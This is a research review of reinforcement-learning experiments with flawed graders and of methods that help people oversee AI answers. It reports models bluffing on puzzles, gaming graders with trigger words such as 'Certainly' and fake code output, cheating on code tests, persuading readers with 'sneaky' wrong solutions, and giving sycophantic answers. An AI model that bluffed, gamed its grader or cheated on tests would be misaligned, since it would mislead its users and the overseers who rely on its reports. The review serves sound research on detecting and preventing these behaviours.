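In the version for code, $h$ is the chance that the model calls a program buggy, and each $W$ is the sum of $h(1-h)$ over programs of that kind. A program adds 0.25 if the model is evenly split on it and nothing if the model always gives the same verdict. The factor $s$ measures how far an update on correct programs changes the verdict on faulty ones, compared with an update on other faulty programs. The success rate $\tilde p$ gives more weight to programs on which the model still gives both verdicts.

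For the coder, $s$ was 0.89 and the ratio of the two sums was 1.04, so $\kappa$ was about 0.92. With an adjustment for the difference between $\tilde p$ and $p$, honesty should rise immediately only if $pr/b$ is above about 2.1. As the model becomes consistent on correct programs, $W_{\text{correct}}$ shrinks and the required ratio falls towards 1. Honesty can then recover if the model still makes some attempts.

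The researchers tested this explanation by training the coder at 1.25 on faulty programs alone. The early fall disappeared, and after ten steps the model called 92% of faulty programs buggy. But by step 30 it called every correct program buggy too. Giving no reward for CORRECT would probably cause the same problem, because the model would then get no reward for either verdict on a correct program. Developers can avoid rewarding unchecked claims when both answers have checkable proofs, as in the logic puzzles, but not when only one does.

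### When the honest verdict pays too much

The coder's results show why setting the ratio very high to prevent bluffing is a mistake. The last column averages the results for the two kinds of program, which were equally common in the test.

| $pr/b$ | Faulty programs called buggy, step 10 | Faulty programs called buggy, step 100 | Correct programs called correct, step 100 | Average accuracy, step 100 |
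|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 22% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| 1.25 | 26% | 39% | 97% | 68% |
| 2.00 | 51% | 74% | 79% | 76.5% |
| 3.00 | 87% | 93% | 45% | 69% |

Before this training, the coder labeled 66% of faulty programs buggy and 80% of correct ones correct, an average of 73%. After training at a ratio of 3, it caught far more bugs but mislabeled more correct programs, and its average fell below 73%. Phi's accuracy on correct programs also fell, from 74% to 52%.

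The models received no reward for these false alarms, whereas answering CORRECT on a correct program earned 0.3. The false alarms arose because the large reward for finding bugs in faulty programs also changed the models' verdicts on correct ones. Bottman and Oblomkov used measurements taken before training to estimate that this spillover begins to outweigh the reward for answering CORRECT at a ratio between about 2.15 and 2.2. The good result at 2 and the bad one at 3 are consistent with that estimate but do not confirm it precisely.

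These code models therefore had a very narrow range between an early fall in honesty and a rise in false alarms. The honesty measure counts only faulty programs, so a model that called every program buggy would score 100%. A developer who tracked only that score would have chosen the highest ratio.

### Paying generously first

The early fall suggests that developers could start training with the checker at a high ratio, which raises the success rate and lets the model's verdicts on the other items settle. They could then lower the ratio once the trained model's own success rate keeps it above 1.

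Bottman and Oblomkov tried this on the two-level logic puzzles, training for 100 steps at a ratio of 3 and then 100 at 0.95. The success rate had reached 0.866 when they cut the ratio, so the true ratio was 1.06. The model stayed between 89% and 99% honest. Models trained at 0.95 from the start fell as low as 6% honest before recovering.

In the generous phase on the harder puzzles, the researchers rewarded only valid proofs, which raised the success rate from 0.66 to 0.77. They then used a reward that put the original model at 0.92 and the improved one at 1.07. In three runs, the improved model never fell below 67% honest and ended at 78% to 82%, while the original model ended at 20% to 47%.

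These comparisons favour the schedule somewhat, because the scheduled models had more training in total. Part of the benefit may come from settling the other verdicts rather than from better proofs. When the generous phase used the lottery, the success rate did not rise. Honesty fell to 29% after the cut but finished at 83%. The researchers did not test the schedule on code, where a generous ratio could cause false alarms.

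### Collapsed models still separate true from false

Bottman and Oblomkov tested whether a model that answers "follows" to every puzzle has lost the ability to tell the two kinds apart. They used a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input. They fitted the probe before reinforcement learning, when it was 99% accurate on the two-level puzzles, and then applied it unchanged to ten collapsed models.

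Given one puzzle whose goal followed and one whose goal didn't, the probe ranked them correctly 92% to 99% of the time. The models' activations still contained this difference after their answers had stopped reflecting it. "Bluffing" is therefore a fair description of those answers, though a probe cannot show that a model used the information or intended to mislead anyone.

The probe would have been a poor lie detector with its original cutoff. Training had shifted the activations so far that the probe misclassified 55% to 98% of the puzzles whose goal did not follow. Its ranking of the puzzles still held, but a developer would need fresh puzzles with known answers to find a new cutoff. The test also covered only logic puzzles, and the probe read the activations at a single position in the text.

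All these results come from models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, trained for 30 to 200 steps. Larger models probably have a threshold too, because it follows from how GRPO works. The exact safe range may differ, because it depends on how strongly training on one kind of item affects another.

### Graders that make random mistakes

On a faulty program, this reward amounts to a grader that accepts every wrong verdict and only some of the right ones. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, studied graders whose mistakes are random. They summarised a grader by subtracting its false-positive rate from its true-positive rate, which is the share of right answers it accepts:

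$$J = \text{true-positive rate} - \text{false-positive rate}$$

When every accepted answer earns one point, $J$ is the average reward for a right answer minus the average reward for a wrong one. According to the analysis, training makes the model more accurate when $J$ is positive and less accurate when it is negative. If right and wrong answers sound equally confident and raters judge only by tone, $J$ is zero and more training does not help. If raters accept 70% of confident wrong answers and 30% of hedged right ones, $J$ is −0.4 and training makes the model worse.

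Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems. They randomly flipped verdicts from an extensive set of tests and did five runs for each combination of error rates. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems on its first attempt.

| $J$ | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.16% |
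| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 20.8% |

The sign of $J$ correctly predicted every time whether the model would improve or get worse, and a small negative value almost destroyed the model's ability. The researchers argue that random grading errors affect only the speed of learning, so a model trained with a poor but useful grader should eventually catch up, but their runs ended too early to show this.

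The two rows with a $J$ of 0.3 suggest that accepting wrong answers does more harm than rejecting right ones. The researchers' formula could explain this, because GRPO divides by the spread of the scores. If 13% of answers are right, the strict grader accepts about 4% of all answers and the lenient one about 74%. The strict grader's scores have a much smaller spread, so the same $J$ produces a push about 2.3 times as strong.

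### Mistakes that a model can learn to trigger

Real graders often make the same mistake whenever an answer has a certain feature. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared such systematic errors with random ones in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With an accurate grader, the models' accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%.

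Random errors delayed learning but hardly changed final accuracy, as Rad's team would predict. Systematic rejection of right answers also only delayed learning, even when the grader rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive words that fooled the language detector.

Graders that systematically accepted wrong answers did lasting damage. In one test, the grader accepted any answer that contained the word "Certainly". The models learned to open with it and their working was still mostly correct, but their accuracy levelled off below that of models trained with an accurate grader. When the accepted word was "python", the models wrote fake code with an invented output, and accuracy fell almost to zero.

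The two words had different effects because they came with different habits. Egashira and colleagues measured whether answers containing a trigger phrase were better or worse than average before training. Common phrases found in worse answers tended to cause collapse, while those found in better answers tended to cause a plateau. Rewarding a confident tone may therefore harm accuracy less on subjects where a model's confident answers are usually its better ones. Where confident answers are mostly guesses, the result could be closer to the "python" case.

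These results limit how far $J$ can be trusted. In the tests with trigger words, the grader accepted every right answer, so $J$ could never fall below zero, but accuracy still collapsed. Rad and colleagues assume that a grader's mistakes depend only on whether an answer is right, and a trigger word breaks that assumption. The error rate at the start of training was also a poor guide, because a rare trigger causes few errors until the model learns to use it.

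A grader that makes fewer errors can still do more harm. When the grader accepted answers within a certain distance above or below the true sum, training reached a plateau. When the researchers halved this range to cover only answers that were too high, or only those that were too low, the results were worse because the errors were all in the same direction.

Flawed tests don't always cause this much trouble. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied naturally occurring errors in weak sets of code tests, using three model families. On average, the tests still separated right answers from wrong ones, and training on them did not make wrong answers more common in any family. But in one run, close to half of the reward that leaked through the tests went to programs with real bugs. An average can therefore look safe even when the model is being rewarded for mistakes on a particular kind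 of task.

### Where to spend a few accurate checks

Developers who cannot fix a flawed grader can add a limited number of accurate checks. Egashira and colleagues replaced their flawed grader with an accurate one at regular intervals. Where training had plateaued, using the accurate grader on every tenth step was enough to repair most of the damage. Where training had collapsed, they needed it on every second step. In most cases the models kept the trigger and combined it with correct working. Similar checks on a chatbot might make it more accurate but leave it equally confident about everything.

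The outcome also depends on what share of the model's accepted answers are wrong when training starts. In a simplified simulation by Moya and colleagues, training increased the number of right answers when that share was 10%. At 30%, right answers became more common and then less common, and at 50% they declined throughout. Wrong answers influence training in proportion to their share of accepted answers, so a large share tends to grow.

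Moya and colleagues also prove that no adjustment based only on the training record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing right answers, because it is impossible to tell from the record which accepted answers are wrong. A penalty for drifting from the starting model has the same limitation.

Accurate checks supply the missing information. They worked well in the digit-replacement task, but the model there had only half a billion parameters. The theoretical guarantee for such checks assumes that they cover every kind of error the model makes. Partial checks can still work if correcting the errors they find also reduces the errors they miss.

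In their programming experiment, Li and colleagues almost eliminated cheating by checking every passing attempt at each chosen problem, starting with the problems on which the fewest attempts had passed. When they did the same in random order, with the same penalty and budget, 36% to 52% of attempts were still cheats late in training. During the first five training steps, 55% to 63% of the targeted checks found a cheat, compared with 44% to 46% of the random ones.

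Targeted checking worked only if a caught cheat scored less than an ordinary failure. When the researchers checked the eight problems with the fewest passes at each step, 46% of attempts late in training were cheats if caught cheats and ordinary failures scored the same, and 0.04% were if a caught cheat scored −2.5. If every passing answer in a group is a cheat, scoring the cheats as ordinary failures gives every answer in the group the same score, so the model learns nothing from that group under GRPO. Scoring the cheats lower than the other failures trains the model to cheat less.

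Targeted checks on 20% of passing answers stopped the cheating, but with checks on only 10%, cheating remained at 40% to 45%. Raising the penalty while still checking 10% reduced cheating to about 2%, but it then returned and reached 45% when the researchers continued the run.

Random checking can reduce cheating but still hurt performance. In the number-puzzle experiment, Li and colleagues tried two methods that checked at random and scaled up the corrections to match full checking on average. Both greatly reduced cheating, but the models' success rates on new puzzles were 6 to 12 percentage points lower than those of models trained with targeted checks. Full checking came within about two points of the targeted method, which used 28% as many checks as full checking. The researchers concluded that the loss came from the randomness of the corrections and how the checks were allocated.

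Their result and the lottery experiment both show that rewards with the same average can train very different models. Like the other studies, they also show that a grader's overall error rate is not enough to predict what a model will learn. Developers also need to know which mistakes the model can repeat, how often it already makes them, and whether an honest attempt earns more reward than a mistake the grader misses.

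### Do these results reach open-ended questions?

None of these experiments used open-ended questions. The researchers always had the right answers, even when they hid them from the grader, so they could measure the errors and supply accurate checks. Bottman and Oblomkov say nobody has tested their threshold on open-ended tasks, and Rad and colleagues leave AI judges and creative writing to future work. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on flawed graders, notes that more and more rewards, such as majority votes and AI judges' scores, don't use a trusted answer key or test. Developers cannot calculate $J$ for such a reward unless they find the right answers some other way.

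The threshold may still apply where evidence can confirm only one side of a question. For example, a rater may be able to confirm a warning about combining two drugs by opening the safety notice that the model cites, but unable to confirm that the combination is safe. If half of the model's citations support its warnings, the reward for a supported warning must be more than twice the reward for an unsupported reassurance for training to favor warnings. If the reward is far higher than that, the model may warn people about harmless combinations, as the code models reported bugs in correct programs.

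The same calculation gives a worse result for a question such as whether there is life elsewhere in the Milky Way. No evidence the model could cite today would settle it, so $p$ is zero and $pr$ is zero however large the reward for proof. Any positive reward for a confident claim then makes bluffing the better choice.

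## Can graders be helped to check more?

When graders cannot check an answer on their own, developers can give them quoted sources, a written critique, or a second model that argues the other side. This help may lead graders to reject more wrong answers, or it may only make them more confident in verdicts that are no better than before. Researchers can find out which happens by testing graders on answers already known to be right or wrong. They must count right answers rejected as well as wrong answers accepted, because a grader could catch every error by rejecting every answer.

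### Quotations in place of research

OpenAI's *WebGPT* (2021) and DeepMind's GopherCite, described in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022), were early attempts to help raters check answers. Both systems backed their answers with quoted sources, so raters could compare an answer with its evidence without doing the research themselves. GopherCite could not invent quotations because its software restricted them to exact text from the documents it had retrieved. Raters judged whether each answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it.

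It is easier for a rater to check whether a quotation supports an answer than whether the answer is true, because the first check requires only the answer and the quotation. To check truth, the rater must also know whether the source is reliable, what the rest of it says, and whether better sources disagree. In the lithium example, a model could answer "yes" and quote a real health page saying that ibuprofen is safe for most adults. A rater might well call that answer plausible and supported, although following it could harm the patient.

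This problem is worse when the model can choose what to quote. Suppose 2% of the pages on some subject contain a sentence that seems to support a false claim. A model that reads 100 of these pages at random has an 87% chance of finding at least one such sentence. The rater sees the quotation but not the pages the model passed over. Rewarding well-supported answers also rewards models for picking convincing quotations, and requiring quotations to be genuine doesn't prevent this.

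Users may not even check whether citations support the claims they are attached to. *Search Arena* (2025) analysed which answers people preferred from AI systems that search the web. It sorted citations by whether they supported the claim, contradicted it or were irrelevant, and estimated how the number of each kind affected users' choices. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, so users rewarded them almost equally. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

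Answers with many citations may also be better in other ways, which could explain part of both coefficients. But if users had been reading the sources, supporting citations should have had a clearly larger effect than irrelevant ones. These users were choosing the answer they liked, so raters given explicit instructions like GopherCite's might do better.

### A critic that points out errors

An AI critic can direct a grader's attention to a particular mistake. But a grader who can't judge an answer may not be able to judge a critique of it either, so training a critic on graders' approval could simply produce plausible complaints. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, dealt with this by planting errors. They trained CriticGPT, a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, to review code:

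1. A contractor added a subtle bug to code that ChatGPT had written, and described the bug.
2. The contractor checked that an existing AI critic missed it in at least one of three attempts.
3. The same contractor ranked several critiques of the altered code, knowing where the bug was.
4. The researchers trained a reward model on the rankings, then used PPO to train the critic on its scores.

Because the contractors knew about at least one real error, they could check whether a critique had found it. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse in automated tests.

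The researchers compared CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT with contractors from the pool that supplied ChatGPT's training data. The contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent around 50 minutes on each review. Both models caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred AI critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

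The critics also invented more bugs and made more trivial complaints than people did. Longer critiques caught more real problems but also contained more false ones. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments, which they could edit or delete, wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone. Their reviews contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's but were no more thorough, so the contractors mainly helped by removing false alarms.

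A critic can be useful even when most of its complaints are wrong. Suppose 10 of 100 answers contain a serious error, and a critic flags 8 of those and 18 of the 90 sound answers. A grader who believed every flag would be wrong about 18 of the 26 flagged answers, or 69%. But a grader who properly checked those 26 answers would find 8 errors, compared with an average of 2.6 from checking 26 answers at random.

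McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a rater had called "flawless", most of which was not code. When the critic flagged a problem, contractors reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, they said the critic had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters who reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time.

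The comparison probably makes the critic look better than it is, because the critic had already picked out the suspicious answers in the first group. The answers also had no planted errors to check the critiques against, so some ratings may have fallen because a critique was convincing rather than right. The planted bugs are better evidence that the critic catches errors.

The researchers did not train a model on ratings made with the critic's help. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model, but warned that critics could introduce new, consistent biases into the ratings. In experiments by Egashira's team, consistent mistakes did far more damage than random ones.

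### Evidence without a verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested which parts of an AI assistant's work help people check facts. They used 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models, each labelled accurate or inaccurate by high-quality raters. An AI fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of runs that gave that verdict as the AI's confidence.

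The AI was right about 87.7% of the sentences, and a majority vote of ordinary online raters was right about 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the raters' majority was right about 71.3% and the AI about 60.5%. Giving those sentences to people and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Drawing on earlier research on combining judgments, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports that this works only when people and the AI make different mistakes.

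Jain and colleagues then gave different groups of raters different parts of the AI's output for the low-confidence sentences. The table shows individual raters' accuracy, split by whether the AI's verdict was right.

| What raters saw | AI verdict right | AI verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | No reliable change | No reliable change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% (no reliable change) |
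| The above, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Reliably worse |
| The above, with confidence as well | 84% | Reliably worse |
| Verdict and confidence only | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
| Two opposing cases | No reliable change | No reliable change |

Only quotations without a verdict improved people's accuracy when the AI was right without lowering it when the AI was wrong. Reasoning and a verdict together improved accuracy most when the AI was right, but misled people when it was wrong, despite repeated warnings that it could be mistaken. Adding a well-calibrated confidence score did not solve this problem.

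The value of showing a verdict therefore depends on how often the AI is right. On these sentences it was right around 60% of the time, and in those cases reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy by about 15 points. A loss of about 22 points on the remaining sentences would cancel that gain. If the AI were right 90% of the time and the gain stayed the same, raters would be more accurate on average than without reasoning and verdicts, even if they got all of the remaining 10% wrong. A developer who tests an assistant on typical answers could therefore easily choose a design that fails on the doubtful answers people most need to check.

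Raters given quotations got 84.5% of the low-confidence sentences right by majority vote, and the combined system got 91.3% right overall. Some of that improvement may have come from practice, because the researchers compared these results with those from an earlier, unaided round with the same pool of raters. In a later round, unaided individuals got 82.7% of all the sentences right, up from 75.1% in the first round. Quotations no longer helped these more practised raters, and showing them the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence made them less accurate.

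Jain and colleagues counted "Can't confidently assess" as a wrong answer, so their results cannot show whether an aid made raters better at recognising when they didn't know or only more willing to give a verdict.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) also looked at questions on which an AI had low confidence. It tested an aid called top-2 assistance, which showed people the AI's answers directly. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 points on the 46 questions the AI got right. It also rose by 5.3 points on the 76 the AI got wrong, though that gain could be due to chance. The paper calls this over-reliance because people often adopted wrong AI answers. But the aid did not make them less accurate than people without help, so this would not count as over-reliance by the measure that Jain and colleagues used.

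### Two models that argue

A model that quotes a source can leave out relevant passages, and debate gives an opposing model a reason to supply them. *AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method, in which two models take turns defending different answers and a judge who knows less than either picks the winner. Each model earns a reward only for winning, so it benefits from exposing the other's mistakes.

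Suppose the models disagree about the sum of 1,024 numbers, and the judge has time to check only one number. The model with the wrong total must give a subtotal for each half of the list. Because the total is wrong, at least one subtotal is wrong, and the opponent picks it. The first model must then divide that half in the same way. After ten rounds, the dispute is about a single number. The judge can expose the false total by checking that number, provided the opponent can find a wrong subtotal each time.

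That condition is a serious weakness. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater can build a long argument with a flaw that neither side can locate. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to show which step is wrong.

Most debate experiments have used reading questions about stories that the debaters can read and the judge can't. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), people argued over such questions. Judges saw only the arguments and short quotations from the story, and chose the right answer 84% of the time. When a single expert argued for an answer that was right half the time, judges chose correctly 74% of the time.

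In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used language models as the debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% of the time when they had neither the story nor any arguments. For AI judges, the figures were 76% and 48%.

Khan and colleagues also tested whether more persuasive debaters would lead judges to false answers. Judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, probably because both sides gained skill and the side with the right answer had more in the story to quote. When there is only one advocate, its skill helps whichever answer it defends. Wen's team found that readers were misled in a situation closer to this one.

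Other results are less encouraging. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, gave people one written argument for each answer. The arguments did not make them more accurate, but selected excerpts from the text did. Jain and colleagues showed their raters two opposing cases, in effect also a one-turn debate, and this did not help either. Neither test let the debaters answer each other, which is the step that exposes the wrong subtotal in the example above.

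Jain and colleagues read the earlier research as showing that debate helps only when the debaters know something the judge does not. Debaters often do have such knowledge on questions the grader cannot check, such as whether an AI agent's report matches logs that the grader has not seen. Debate helps much less with whether there is life elsewhere in the Milky Way, because neither side has evidence that could settle the question.

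### Training a model to be checkable

A prover–verifier game changes the answers so that a weaker grader can check them. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021), Anil, Zhang and colleagues train a powerful network, the prover, to convince a weaker one, the verifier, of a particular answer, whether or not it is right. The verifier is rewarded for choosing correctly, so it has to learn which messages it can rely on. On two simple algorithmic tasks, the verifier learned to use the prover's messages reliably, and it continued to do so when the researchers stopped training it and optimised the messages only to convince it.

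Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to school maths in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. They repeated a cycle of training:

1. Train a small verifier to predict whether a written solution is correct, using problems with known answers.
2. Train a larger model as a "helpful" prover, which earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing.
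3. Train a "sneaky" prover as well, which earns reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier finds convincing.
4. Add the new solutions to the verifier's training data and begin again.

The sneaky prover is meant to find the verifier's weaknesses before the helpful prover can exploit them. During training, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover became more accurate. People working under time pressure also became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By contrast, training a model only to reach correct answers could make its solutions harder to follow.

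However, people became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions. Training against a small verifier made the prover's errors more convincing to people too, even as the verifier itself became more robust. This need not harm users directly, because developers would deploy only the helpful prover. But people's improvement depended on the prover trying to be correct, so a human grader who doubted that it was trying could not rely on clear working as a sign that a solution was right.

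The method also needs an answer key to determine which solutions get the helpful reward and which get the sneaky one. It could still help with unverifiable questions if models trained to write checkable solutions in maths also did so in other subjects, but the maths results do not show whether they would.

### AI judges on questions experts find hard

If AI judges were as reliable as experts, developers could use them on questions that ordinary raters can't judge. *SoundnessBench* (2026) compared AI and expert verdicts on research proposals and found that an AI judge's verdicts can depend heavily on its instructions. Under a standard prompt, Llama-3.3-70B, an older open model from Meta, accepted every sound proposal but flagged only 5.4% of the unsound ones. Under an aggressive prompt, it flagged 55.6% of the unsound proposals but also rejected about a quarter of the sound ones. Its $J$,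 the acceptance rate for right answers minus that for wrong ones, rose from about 0.05 to 0.30.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked whether models can tell which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals from 45 prompts. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring each one. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

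Discussion is one way to help graders, and Baig and colleagues found that its effect depended on how sure the graders were. They checked each preference against the judgments of researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion.

| Researcher's stated confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
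| All preferences | 53% | 49% |

Discussion did not raise agreement overall or make researchers more confident. They were strongly confident in about a fifth of their preferences before discussion, and in slightly fewer afterwards. But after discussion, strong confidence better predicted what other researchers would think.

The final test kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher had, with strong confidence, scored one at least two points above the other. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with 77% of these choices. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with 60%. Almost all the others were close to chance, including Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, even though both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points, so even Fable's lead over chance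 is narrow. Fable's score rose from 48% to 60% as it used more computation for reasoning, but no other model improved consistently.

Fable's mistakes followed a pattern. It scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different prompts. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same set-up, it got only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs right. On those pairs, models put too much weight on how well a proposal answered its prompt, despite instructions not to focus on this. Removing the prompt raised their accuracy on those pairs by 17 points. A model trained on such a judge's verdicts could learn to match its proposals closely to the request, whether or not the research is worth doing.

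In the comments on the online post about *TASTE*, a co-author accepted that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked. The models had no such discussion. One commenter calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, which may have been too little to form a considered opinion.

The test also measures agreement with researchers, so a model that disagrees with them loses a point even if its preferred proposal would have led to better research.

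## Can an honest answer be rewarded when nobody can check it?

Graders cannot check some answers, however much help they get. Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of debate, called the facts behind such answers *inaccessible information* in a 2020 essay. *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* illustrates the problem with a world that has machine learning but no Newtonian mechanics. People there train a model on a few hundred days of observations, and it accurately predicts how the planets will move across the sky. They can check its predictions by watching the sky, but they have no way to check its explanation of why the planets move that way.

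Christiano compares two ways a model could come to answer questions, which are putting what it has learned into words and predicting which answer will most please its grader. Both produce the true answer on questions the grader can check, because nothing else scores as well. If the grader can't check, the pleasing answer scores at least as well as the honest one, and better whenever the truth sounds slightly wrong. Christiano suspects that honest reporting is also harder to learn, because the model has to translate its internal knowledge into words, whereas a capable model can already predict its grader. Although the essay argues this without an experiment, no later result in this area has removed the difficulty.

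Developers could score answers against one another, train honesty on checkable questions and hope it carries over, or reward a separate report on how the model arrived at its answer.

### Paying for answers that are surprisingly common

In 2004 Dražen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum, a way to pay people for honest answers without knowing the right ones. Each person gives an answer and also predicts how many others will give it. An answer earns more when it turns out to be more common than the group predicted:

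$$\text{information score} = \ln\frac{\text{share who gave the answer}}{\text{average predicted share}}$$

The average here is a geometric mean. A second score rewards accurate predictions, so nobody gains by distorting them.

Suppose a large panel of pharmacists has to say whether a new pair of drugs is dangerous together. They all believe that the share of the panel who privately think so is equally likely to be 40% or 10%. A pharmacist who thinks the pair is dangerous treats that opinion as evidence of what others think, so they put the chance of the 40% case at 80% and expect 34% of the panel to agree. One who thinks the pair is safe puts the chance of the 40% case at 40% and expects 22% of the panel to call it dangerous. If everyone else answers honestly, the information scores are as follows.

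| Answer | If 40% think it dangerous | If 10% think it dangerous | Average expected by someone who thinks it dangerous | Average expected by someone who thinks it safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dangerous" | 0.42 | −0.83 | 0.17 | −0.33 |
| "Safe" | −0.20 | 0.16 | −0.12 | 0.02 |

Both kinds of pharmacist expect to earn more by saying what they think. In the 40% case, the minority answer earns more than the majority one, which could not happen under a simple vote. But the calculation doesn't depend on whether the drugs are dangerous. The method pays people for reporting what they believe, so a sincere mistake can earn as much as a correct answer.

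It also needs a large group whose members share the same starting beliefs, and honesty is rewarded only if the others are honest too. If everybody reported the opposite of what they thought and adjusted their predictions to match, they would earn the same reward as if they had all been honest.

### Training a model against its own answers

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) used this score as a training reward in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*. They wrote 1,000 true-or-false questions, each paired with a user's stated opinion, and trained SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, on 800 of them. The model answered each question 64 times and predicted what percentage of people would say "true". Those 64 responses served as the panel, so the training didn't require knowing the correct answers.

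Before training, the user's opinion changed the model's answer on 23% of the test questions. After training, it did so on 4%. Accuracy under this pressure rose from 80% to 93%, while accuracy without it fell by two percentage points. The method seems to work here because the model could often answer correctly without the pressure but changed its answer to match the user's opinion.

The result did not carry over well to other models. Under the same ordinary prompt, three of the four others changed their answers slightly more often after training, though chance could explain these increases. The fourth improved by nine points, but only at a stage of training that the researchers had picked using the correct answers. It is also unclear why SmolLM3 improved. It did nearly as well when the researchers rewarded only the predictions, although that part of the score does not depend on which answer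 the model gives. Mytsyk and colleagues acknowledge that if a model's beliefs were wrong, their reward would preserve the error.

### Paying for answers that help predict other answers

The truth serum belongs to a wider family of methods called peer prediction. A common version rewards a respondent when their answer helps predict what someone else will say, on the theory that two people reporting on the same world will tend to give related answers.

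Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied this to language models. A small model, which they call the expert, estimates the probability that one model will give a certain answer $A_t$. It then reads another model's answer $A_s$ and estimates again. The second model earns

$$\ln P(A_t \mid A_s) - \ln P(A_t)$$

It earns 0.69 if its answer raises the estimate from 20% to 40%, and loses 0.69 if its answer misleads the expert and lowers the estimate to 10%.

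The researchers first trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. They then built 120,000 pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers and used DPO to train the model towards the high-scoring ones. This restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than using a 7-billion-parameter model as an ordinary AI judge, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. However, the same training had little effect on a normal Llama model, which is harder to make more truthful than one deliberately trained to deceive.

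Small experts often did better than large ones. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert has to rely on the answers it reads, so a misleading answer harms its predictions more and gets a lower score. They also tested the reading model that Wen's team had trained to persuade people, and weak experts could again tell its answers from an honest model's.

The scores tracked accuracy much better in some subjects than in others. Across question categories, the correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. This is a serious limitation because models have the most reason to guess when asked for isolated facts such as birthdays.

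The results also depended on how many of the models were deceptive. With four models and a 7-billion-parameter expert, honest models scored higher than deceptive ones when one of the four was deceptive, but lower when two or three were. A smaller expert gave better results, though they were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. In training, all the answers may come from copies of one model with the same tendencies, so developers can't assume that most of the answers are honest.

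### Forecasts that nobody will ever settle

Reciprocal scoring applies a similar idea to questions about the distant future, or about what would have happened under a different policy. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) reward forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say. The blog post *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if each team expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one for them all to give.

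To test whether this works, the researchers had to use questions whose answers would later be known. They gave 1,284 people ten forecasting tasks and randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. One group was rewarded for predicting the real outcomes, another for predicting other forecasts (reciprocal scoring), and the third had neither reward. Both rewarded groups were more accurate than the third. According to the survey *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), people under reciprocal scoring were slightly less accurate than those rewarded for predicting real outcomes, but the difference was not significant. The two rewarded groups spent as much time on the questions as each other and consulted as many sources.

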